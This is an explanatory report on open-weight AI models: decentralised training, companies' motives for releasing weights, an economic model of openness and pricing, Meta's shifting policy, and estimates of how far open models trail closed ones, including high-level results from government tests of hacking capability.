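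Pluralis Research, an Australian start-up, came closer to using ordinary computers. It split its model into seven stages so that no participant had to hold all of it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, the network still achieved 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a data centre would have.

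Pluralis wants to make it impossible for any participant to extract a model's complete weights, so that the people who contributed computing power can share the income. The training process would be open, but if nobody could download the model, it would not even be open-weight.

The size of training runs is still the main problem. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B and nearly 20,000 times as much as Pluralis's model. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Growth may have slowed since then, because neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis's model, which both appeared after that estimate, used more compute than the largest decentralised run Epoch AI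 had already recorded.

Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on people's home computers. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, a more generous comparison, has equipment worth about $30 billion. That would pay for a data centre of around one gigawatt, which could train a frontier model by the standards of 2025. But Bitcoin's operators earn coins that they can sell at once, while an AI network would first have to make a model that people would pay for.

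More participants also make training less efficient. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which going from one site to eight reduced quality as much as cutting compute by a third. If that trend held, training across 10,000 sites would take six times as much computation for the same result. Epoch AI concludes that much larger runs are technically feasible but that decentralised developers probably won't reach frontier scale this decade.

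The leading companies can use these methods too, and with better network connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a single training run across a dozen giant sites thousands of kilometres apart. If communicating less often makes training across distant data centres practical, the companies that own the most data centres may gain more than the volunteers.

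### Can communities keep pace?

Communities cannot currently keep pace with the frontier in general-purpose language models, and I think this is mostly because they lack money. In 2022 a public grant of €3 million was enough to train a model the size of GPT-3. By 2026 a much more skilled team with a larger gift had a two-hundredth of the compute that a closed model had used a year earlier. A donor or government could change this with several billion dollars a year, but that would create a large institution, whatever licence it chose for its models.

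Open development might still make up some of the difference by being a better way to do research. Recht (2026) argues in *The World Is Something We Make* that machine learning has advanced through shared code, data and benchmarks, and that people can make a truly open language model if they choose to. Ai2 and Marin have already done so. But sharing also speeds up closed laboratories such as Anthropic, whose engineers can read about Marin's failed experiments without publishing their own.

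Companies have relied on shared work from the start. According to Hall, about 60% of GPT-3's training data came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. EleutherAI's software for testing language models became an industry standard. Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in 2023, and it lets people run models on their own laptops. Outside researchers have used Ai2's models to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge that would have been hard to trace in a closed system. These contributions fit the Linux pattern well, because one person can improve a dataset or a testing tool without paying for a training run.

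The same is true of adapting a finished model. Harshit Varma, a researcher at Berkeley, used a new training method to make Snowball better at using the command line. Other developers compress models for cheaper hardware or train them further on a particular language. They can start from a model that cost someone else millions of dollars, but the strongest models available to them come from companies, which can stop publishing new weights at any time.

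## Why do private firms release model weights, and will they continue?

The table lists nine companies that publish strong open-weight models, with a leading model from each. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard licences that let people use, change and resell a work with few conditions. A model named in brackets is an earlier one from the same developer, and the terms given apply to that earlier model.

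| Developer | Country | Model | Weights released | Licence or main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moonshot AI** | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Large hosts owe Moonshot payment (K3) |
| **DeepSeek** | China | V4.1 Flash | By October 2026 | MIT (R1) |
| **Alibaba** | China | Qwen3.8 | By October 2026 | Apache 2.0 (Qwen3) |
| **Z.ai** | China | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | MIT (GLM-4.5) |
| **Amazon** | United States | Ergo | December 2026 | Amazon's own: free, with a list of banned uses |
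| **Meta** | United States | Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Meta's own: large hosts need a separate deal |
| **OpenAI** | United States | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| **Mistral** | France | Mistral Large 4 | By December 2026 | Apache 2.0 (Mistral Large 3) |
| **Thinking Machines** | United States | Inkling | July 2026 | Free to download |

The list leaves out some smaller American suppliers, such as Reflection AI. Until October 2026, a much larger share of it would have been Chinese. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

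Almost none of these models is open-source in the stricter sense. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) classifies Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as developers of open-weight rather than open-source models.

### Why give away an expensive model?

Amazon launched Ergo on 1 December 2026. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. Amazon (2026) said it decided to publish the weights because customers want control over their AI, including the freedom to run a model on their own hardware or train it further on their own data.

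Amazon has another reason to release weights, because it rents out the computers that run the models. At one byte per parameter, Ergo fills 1.1 terabytes of memory, so most customers will want to rent. Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that Amazon runs Ergo on Trainium3, a chip it designed, and charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as a free model does for rented chips.

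Ergo's price advantage over Kimi K3.1 Pro is smaller than list prices suggest. A job with a million input tokens and a million output tokens would cost $4 with Ergo and $12 with Kimi at Moonshot's prices. But in Amazon's own test of coding tasks, Ergo cost $1.41 per task and Kimi $1.58, perhaps because Ergo needs more tokens to finish the same job.

Alibaba has a similar business in China. It publishes Qwen models and charges companies to run them on Alibaba Cloud. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and gains whenever anyone runs an open model on its chips.

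Moonshot has no cloud business of that size, and in July 2026 it was short of computers. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had used up its capacity, but it still planned to publish the weights within the month. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that publishing them made commercial sense because other companies could then run K3 on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could. Chinese companies own so little of the world's AI compute that this motive is likely to last for some time.

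Publishing weights also lets Chinese companies reach customers who would never use their servers. A European bank that won't send its documents to Beijing can run Kimi in its own data centre, or pay an American host to run it. Alibaba's chairman appealed to such worries in October 2026, telling an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence. American developers can use the same approach. A hospital that keeps all its patient records on its own machines, for example, can run OpenAI's gpt-oss there.

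Some developers say that openness helps them hire. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that it helped Meta recruit because researchers want to work on open systems that many people will use. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that engineers feel a sense of achievement when others follow their work. Recruitment is probably a minor motive for a rich company, which can attract researchers with pay and compute, as Meta did in 2025.

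A free model can also hurt a competitor that sells one. Meta was well placed to do this with its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. In a July 2024 open letter, Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, as it would a closed developer's, because selling access to models was not Meta's business. The motive is hard to prove because companies rarely admit to wanting to damage a rival, but people at closed developers do see a threat. Krywko reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

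In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) calls this mixture of motives "strategic market openness" and compares it to outsourcing, since the developer builds the expensive core and leaves other firms to adapt and apply it. On this view, competition for technological leadership will keep producing open models, and may produce more of them.

### Openness as a pricing decision

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that a firm chooses its openness and its price together. Their mathematical model, updated in November 2026, has three firms and two periods. The *incumbent* develops an AI model and sells access to it. One of the paper's examples is Alibaba, which publishes Qwen and sells it as a hosted service. The *deployer* adapts the incumbent's model into a product that it sells to users, such as a coding assistant. In the second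 period, an *entrant* offers a rival model, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

Openness (h) covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including its weights, documentation and tools. In the first period, putting E units of effort into adapting the incumbent's model costs the deployer:

E₁² / (1 + h₁)

More openness makes adaptation cheaper, so the deployer builds a better product, more people use it, and the incumbent collects more in fees. But published tools and information also help the deployer to adapt the entrant's model later. The incumbent's protection is the experience that the deployer gains by working with its model. In the second period the deployer's costs are:

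- staying with the incumbent: E₂² / [(1 + kE₁)(1 + h₂)]
- switching to the entrant: E₂² / [(1 + h₁)(1 + h₂)]

Here k measures how much the deployer's experience with the incumbent's model cuts the cost of adapting it again. In the second period both developers charge the same low fee and choose full openness, because there is no later competition to worry about. The deployer therefore stays if:

kE₁ ≥ h₁

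It stays if what it has learned about this model is worth at least as much as the help it would get from public information if it switched.

In one of the paper's examples, the incumbent charges either a high fee of 2.5 or a low fee of 0.5 in the first period, and chooses a level of openness from 0 to 1.5. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use before paying the fee. With these numbers, the equations give the incumbent's total income under three strategies. "Harvest" means charging the high fee, being fully open and letting the deployer leave. "Defend" means charging the high fee but restricting openness just enough to stop the deployer leaving. "Dominate" means charging the low fee, which encourages so much use that the incumbent can be quite open and still keep the deployer.

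| Value of experience (k) | Harvest income | Defend income | Dominate income | Best choice | Fee | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 5.1 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| 0.21 | 7.8 | **8.1** | 7.5 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.26 | 7.8 | 8.8 | **9.5** | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 |

When experience is worth little, the incumbent can keep the deployer only by hiding almost everything, and it would lose more from the reduced use than the deployer is worth. When k, the value of experience, reaches about 0.19, keeping the deployer becomes profitable and openness drops sharply. Above about 0.24, the incumbent does better by cutting its fee. The lower fee increases use, which gives the deployer so much experience that the incumbent can publish nearly everything again.

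Xu and colleagues use "Dominate" to describe one relationship between a developer and a customer, and they caution that it doesn't imply control of the market. They also assume that the two developers' models are about equally capable. Their analysis therefore helps to explain competition among firms with similar products, but not what a firm would do if its model were far better than everyone else's.

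### How a rule requiring openness could backfire

Suppose a government requires full openness (h₁ = 1.5) and k is 0.26. Even at the low fee, the deployer's experience would be worth only 1.46, less than the 1.5 it gains from public information, so the deployer will leave. The incumbent then has no reason to keep its fee low, so it raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5.

The deployer responds by cutting its first-period effort from 5.4 to 3.1, although the model is now easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues measure welfare as the sum of the three firms' profits and the benefit to users. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period but rises by 8.4 in the second because the entrant's model is cheaper to adapt. Total welfare falls from 158.7 to 154.2, or about 3%. Xu and colleagues call such a loss an "openness trap".

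With these numbers, the trap exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267. Below that range the rule raises welfare or changes nothing, and just above it the incumbent would choose full openness even without the rule.

The trap also depends on the assumption that experience with one model is of no use with another. If the deployer can apply much of what it has learned to the entrant's model, the incumbent will struggle to keep the deployer as a customer, whatever it charges. The incumbent then has less reason to offer the low fee that the rule would eliminate, and the trap can disappear.

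Some experience clearly transfers from one model to another. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried the new model with a command that works with any service using OpenAI's request format, though a large product needs far more testing. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) observes that many companies set up an open model once and never replace it. They may keep it because their experience with it is valuable, or just because they haven't looked for something better, which would not support the assumption.

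Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. In another of the paper's examples, the government pays deployers 0.5 per unit of use, and the incumbent responds by becoming less open and raising its fee from 0.8 to 2.5. The deployer then pays 2.0 after the subsidy, up from 0.8.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta has changed its mind about openness more visibly than any other developer.

| Date | Model | Weights | Terms |
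|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | For approved researchers | No commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open | Free, except for firms with over 700 million monthly users |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Meta's apps and paid interface |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Meta's products |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | Muse Model License |

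Meta published several more generations of Llama up to 2025. But in July of that year Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and Muse Spark, which followed in April 2026, was closed. By then Meta was starting to sell access to its models, which weakened its old argument that free weights cost it no revenue.

The first open Muse model, Glimmer, was small, with 30 billion parameters. Meta distilled it from the larger Muse Spark by training it on that model's outputs. In early September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Six weeks later, it published a version of the older Muse Spark 1.2. Three days before that, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) had reported the launch of Meta's new closed models.

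Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, stated the new policy most clearly: "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". Wang cited both safety and capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*), but also said that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), said that people should have the freedom to run advanced models anywhere, including at home.

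The safety reason is plausible. Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people can run it without the filters Meta uses in its own products. But keeping the best model closed also protects Meta's sales, and we can't tell from Wang's statement which reason mattered more.

European law may also have encouraged the split. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act exempts free and open models from some paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". A developer therefore gains less legal benefit from opening its best model. However, Muse Spark Open may not count as free and open, because the Muse licence has so many conditions.

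Products built on Muse Spark Open must carry a label naming the model, and the licence bans military uses and uses in critical infrastructure. Companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that this limit applies to revenue over twelve months, while Lambert says it applies to monthly revenue. Lambert adds that the conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use those outputs to train other models. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst offenders.

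Meta's changes suggest that a developer can withhold future models but can't withdraw those it has already released, though released models soon lose their value. It can also release the next version on worse terms, as Meta did when it released Glimmer under an Apache licence and the next version under Meta's own licence.

Meta's retreat did not end the supply of open weights, because Chinese firms had already taken over. Lambert noted in February 2026 that the open models people talked about had almost always been Llamas, but that over the previous year they had all come from China. In the summer of 2026, companies could still get a strong open model, but the American ones were much weaker. A policy change at any one company is therefore less of a threat to the supply than something that would affect all the Chinese developers at once, such as a change in their government's policy.

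### How open-weight developers pay for training

Amazon, Meta and Alibaba can pay for training with money from their other businesses, and DeepSeek began with a hedge fund's money. The rest rely more heavily on investors. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product, and Mistral raised €1.7 billion that year, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Z.ai raised more than $500 million by listing its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot was preparing its own listing that summer.

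Investors will eventually want revenue, and publishing the weights makes it harder to earn. In the earlier example, a company that downloaded the weights would pay only the running cost of 1 cent per request and could charge just slightly more than that. If the developer matched that price, it would recover almost none of the $6 billion it had spent.

Moonshot has tried several ways around this. It offered K3.1 Pro only through its own service from 23 October 2026 until it published the weights about two weeks later, as TechNode reported on 5 November in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It also sells a version that runs two to three times as fast for twice the price.

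Moonshot's prices have risen too. It charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, compared with $2.50 for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Part of the increase presumably covers higher running costs, since K2 had about 1 trillion parameters and Moonshot's Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model. But the new price matches OpenAI's price for GPT-6.1 Sol, so Moonshot no longer relies on being much cheaper than closed developers, although it still charges half as much as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5.

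Moonshot also wants a share of what other companies earn from its models. In September 2026 TMTPost's *微软、谷歌、亚马逊三大云巨头，现在要给Kimi交模型税了！* reported that Microsoft, Google and Amazon would have to pay it a "model tax". In the example above, a fee of 1 cent per request would double hosts' costs to 2 cents. The developer could then also charge 2 cents and earn 1 cent from each request, whether it or a host answered. It would need 600 billion requests to recover its $6 billion, and it would still earn nothing from customers who run the model for their own use.

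The fee might also encourage hosts to develop their own models. Amazon launched its own model, Ergo, three months after that headline, and owes no one a licence fee for it. There is no evidence that the fee prompted the launch, and Amazon must have started work on Ergo earlier, but owning a model strengthens its position in bargaining with Moonshot.

Hou Hong, writing in Caixin's *Kimi K3之后* (2026), proposes that China, as a form of industrial policy, let developers charge companies that resell their open models instead of banning the models' export. The charges would limit how much foreign firms gain from Chinese models and fund the next ones. They would also make open weights a little more like an ordinary commercial product, because the largest sellers would need permission, though anyone could still inspect and run the model.

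Not every developer will find a way to pay for releasing open models. Lambert describes the market for these models as brutally competitive, with most customers choosing a few successful ones, and expects many small and mid-sized developers to move into a niche or change their business plans.

### Would a firm publish the best model in the world?

Moonshot came close to facing this choice. According to Willison, Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro above every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5 when it appeared. Moonshot published the weights anyway. It had promised to at launch, and breaking that promise would have angered the developers it wanted to attract. Still, the release is the best evidence so far that a firm will publish a model near the frontier.

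The American firms have been more cautious. OpenAI and Meta publish models weaker than the best ones they sell. Amazon has published a strong model, Ergo, but its senior vice president Peter DeSantis described it as "not quite as good as the latest generation of closed-weight models". None of the three has yet given away a model better than those customers could get elsewhere.

Some of the motives for releasing weights would weaken for a firm that took a clear lead. It could charge a high price for access, which free copies would undermine. Customers who distrusted the firm might still use its hosted service if they had no good alternative, and damaging the market for paid models would hurt its own sales. Releasing its model would also carry a greater risk of misuse than releasing one that others had already matched.

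Other reasons to release weights would remain. A leading Chinese developer would still be short of chips and would still have foreign customers who refused to send it their data. Amazon would still earn money from renting out computers, although it could probably earn more by keeping a clearly superior model to itself. Hou points out that none of these choices is fixed while the technology and the business around it are changing so quickly.

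A firm that took the lead could delay releasing its weights instead of stopping altogether. Moonshot waited about two weeks before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, and Meta waited about two months after launching Muse Spark 1.2. By waiting six months or a year, a leader could sell its newest model without competition from free copies and still use older models to attract developers. Everyone who depended on open weights would then be further behind the newest models.

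## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on a broad index of ability. On tests that developers can't study in advance, the lag has often been six months or more. It matters which figure is closer to the truth, because a company that expects an open model to match its paid one in three months has much less reason to sign a long contract than one that expects to wait ten.

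### Measuring the lag

A model's lag is the difference between two dates:

lag at release = date the open weights came out − date a closed model first reached the same score

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag at release for several major open-weight models released since 2024. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so Kimi's lag was 64 days. Moonshot had offered Kimi through its own service for the previous two weeks, but the lag is measured to the release of the weights because Kimi was in effect a closed model until then.

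After a release, the current lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes the weights of a better model. Nobody had done so by 3 December, when Kimi was 93 days behind. The lag will drop when a new open model matches a more recent closed one. Because the lag grows between releases, its average over weeks or months is higher than the lag at release. Over Kimi's first 29 days, the average was about 79 days.

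The gap also depends on which open models a buyer will consider. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, came out 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached the same score, 323, on 9 June. A government agency that refused to use Chinese models would have been six months behind the frontier instead of three.

The time lag and the score gap can change at different rates. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi. When a closed developer releases a much better model, the score gap can jump overnight, while the lag grows by only a day. If neither closed nor open-weight developers release anything for a month, the lag grows by a month and the score gap stays the same.

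Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how differently the score gap and the time lag can change. Before its launch, the best open model trailed by 12 points on a related scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026). The launch cut the gap to 3 points, with Kimi at 55 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, according to Willison. By 4 December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The score gap had roughly quadrupled, while the time lag had grown by less than half. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in this index, which could explain part of the jump.

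### The main estimates

Most other estimates come from three organisations. Epoch AI measures overall ability with its Capabilities Index (ECI) and lists its findings on particular skills in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack into computer systems, and published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, covers more subjects. Its reports, such as *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), compare Chinese models with American ones, which also gives an estimate of the open-weight lag because the leading Chinese models it tests are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

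| Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI: average on the ECI since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests in five subjects | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI: average on the ECI from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Around May 2026 | Time that open models took to reach closed models' scores on 17 benchmarks | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
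| July 2026 | CAISI: GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
| July 2026 | AISI: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI: reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI: GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking skill | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

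Epoch AI's four-month estimate is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Benchmark scores are noisy, so it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. An open model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

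This rule favors open models. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. But the uncertainty range for Kimi's score was 148.4 to 159.3, so the two models might have been equally good. If Epoch AI had required the open model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months.

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag has risen from three months to four, but this is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months. The gap in score also barely changed, from 7 points on the index in the first period to 8 in the second. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

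The estimate from 17 benchmarks measures the time between a closed model first passing a certain score, such as 50%, and an open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them the following January, so the lag for each was just over four months. Eight of the benchmarks have private questions, but some closed developers may have seen parts of them, which would have made their models' scores too high and the lag of 8–10 months too long.

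### One model can have several lags

The choice of test changes the answer even for a single model. The table shows this for two open models. The figures for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index come from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Results the developer published | About 2 months | At most 2 months, for coding |
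| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attack on a company network | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months | 6 months |

In the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results, found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

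CAISI combines its tests in the way that examiners compare pupils who have sat different papers. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. With that gap, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

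### Public tests flatter open models

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can train for a public test without copying its questions, by building practice tasks that closely resemble it. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, so Epoch AI thinks it plausible that their developers do more of this. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, also presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks, since they want to always appear just behind the best closed models. But he calls it naive to explain their success that way, and considers their models genuinely strong.

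CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On GPQA, the public science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, it scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. However, GPQA is too easy to separate these models, which all score above 90%, while PortBench is still difficult, so some of the contrast would remain even if nobody had trained for GPQA.

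Amazon made a similar comparison when it launched Ergo, and ran every test in the table itself. The held-out tests use real tasks from Amazon's businesses, and Amazon kept the data for these tests out of Ergo's training. Scores are out of 100.

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Opus 5.5 (closed) | Fable 5.2 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed, older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSWE** (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
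| **AI SWE** (held out, coding) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 55.3 |
| **Ultra Long Horizon** (held out) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 | 7.3 |
| **Terminal-Bench Science** (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 6.3 |

Kimi beat Opus 5.5 by almost 7 points on DeepSWE but lost to it by 27 points on AI SWE, although both test software engineering. Amazon may have trained Ergo on work that resembles Amazon's own held-out tasks, which could explain why Ergo beat Kimi on those tasks but lost to it on most public tests. It wouldn't explain why Kimi did so much worse than Opus 5.5. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, which makes Opus, but it had little reason to make Opus look good in a post promoting Ergo.

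Terminal-Bench Science is an exception, a public test on which Kimi trailed Opus 5.5 by more than 25 points. It was only at version 0.1, so developers may not have had much time to train for it. But Kimi beat Fable 5.2 by 89.0 to 84.4 on GDPval-AA, a public test of professional tasks that Amazon also ran. People who mostly need that kind of work may not notice any lag.

The held-out scores also show why a model can trail by many points without being many months behind. On Ultra Long Horizon, Ergo scored 40 points lower than Opus 5.5 but almost three times as high as GPT-5.5, released in April. Closed models improved so much over the summer that a model well ahead of the April frontier could still be far behind by September.

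### Longer tasks and unreleased models

Open models usually fall further behind as tasks get longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because a step is too hard or because the model can't keep a long plan going.

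Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If one model completes each step 99% of the time and another 97% of the time, and neither can retry, the first will finish a 32-step task 72% of the time and the second 38%. Real agents can retry, which reduces the difference, but only if they notice their mistakes. Lambert finds that open models handle long contexts less well in practice, so users have to clear an agent's working memory and start again more often.

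Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same simulated attack but was well short of the frontier. In a joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment from July 2026, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The best models managed this for 20 of the flaws on average.

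Some evidence suggests that open models are improving on long tasks too. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, covers the company's test of extended attacks, on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and the open model Kimi K3 did so that summer.

AISI sees the lag as time to prepare, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similar model without safeguards. But models behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, despite being six to seven months behind, could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

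These figures all count from a closed model's public release, but its developer had the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate a gap of 114 days between the end of training and release for Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training its related Mythos model in mid-February 2026. Counting from then, Ergo's lag behind Fable 5 would be 289 days instead of 175. That slightly overstates the lag, because Amazon also had Ergo before launching it. Closed developers may also have models that they never release, for safety or commercial reasons, and no public index can include those.

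Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Testers often run a Chinese developer's model through another host to keep their private questions from the developer, and the model can score lower if that host sets it up badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

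For difficult software work in 2026, six months seems a better estimate than three for how far open-weight models lag the frontier. CAISI's latest overall figure, both sets of hacking tests and Epoch AI's stricter rule all give roughly that figure, though they use different questions and methods.

### From Llama 2 to Kimi K3

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that the gap opens when a closed developer discovers a new way to make models more useful, and closes as other developers work out what it did. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because tests that were hard in 2023 are trivial for 2026 models.

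In the early scaling era, developers improved models mainly by making them larger. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, was the first open model to approach the frontier. Its combined score was 39.9, on a scale where 100 means matching the era's best result on every test, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. The first open model to pass that score was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, almost 20 months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was nearly level with GPT-4o.

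In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and was 12 points behind. Llama 2, from the era before reasoning models, had been 36 points behind. An updated R1 closed the 12-point gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

The third era is that of agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. Cloutier and colleagues date it from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed that model 4.8 months later, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5. By August 2026, Kimi K3 was ahead of Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined score, although the firm's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work.

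Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. That conclusion rests on only three eras, whose starting points they chose afterwards. If the third era is measured from GPT-5.2, the time fell by less than a third, from 8.5 months to 6. They also count an open model as caught up when it matches the first model of an era, even if better models have come out since. When the updated R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already better than both.

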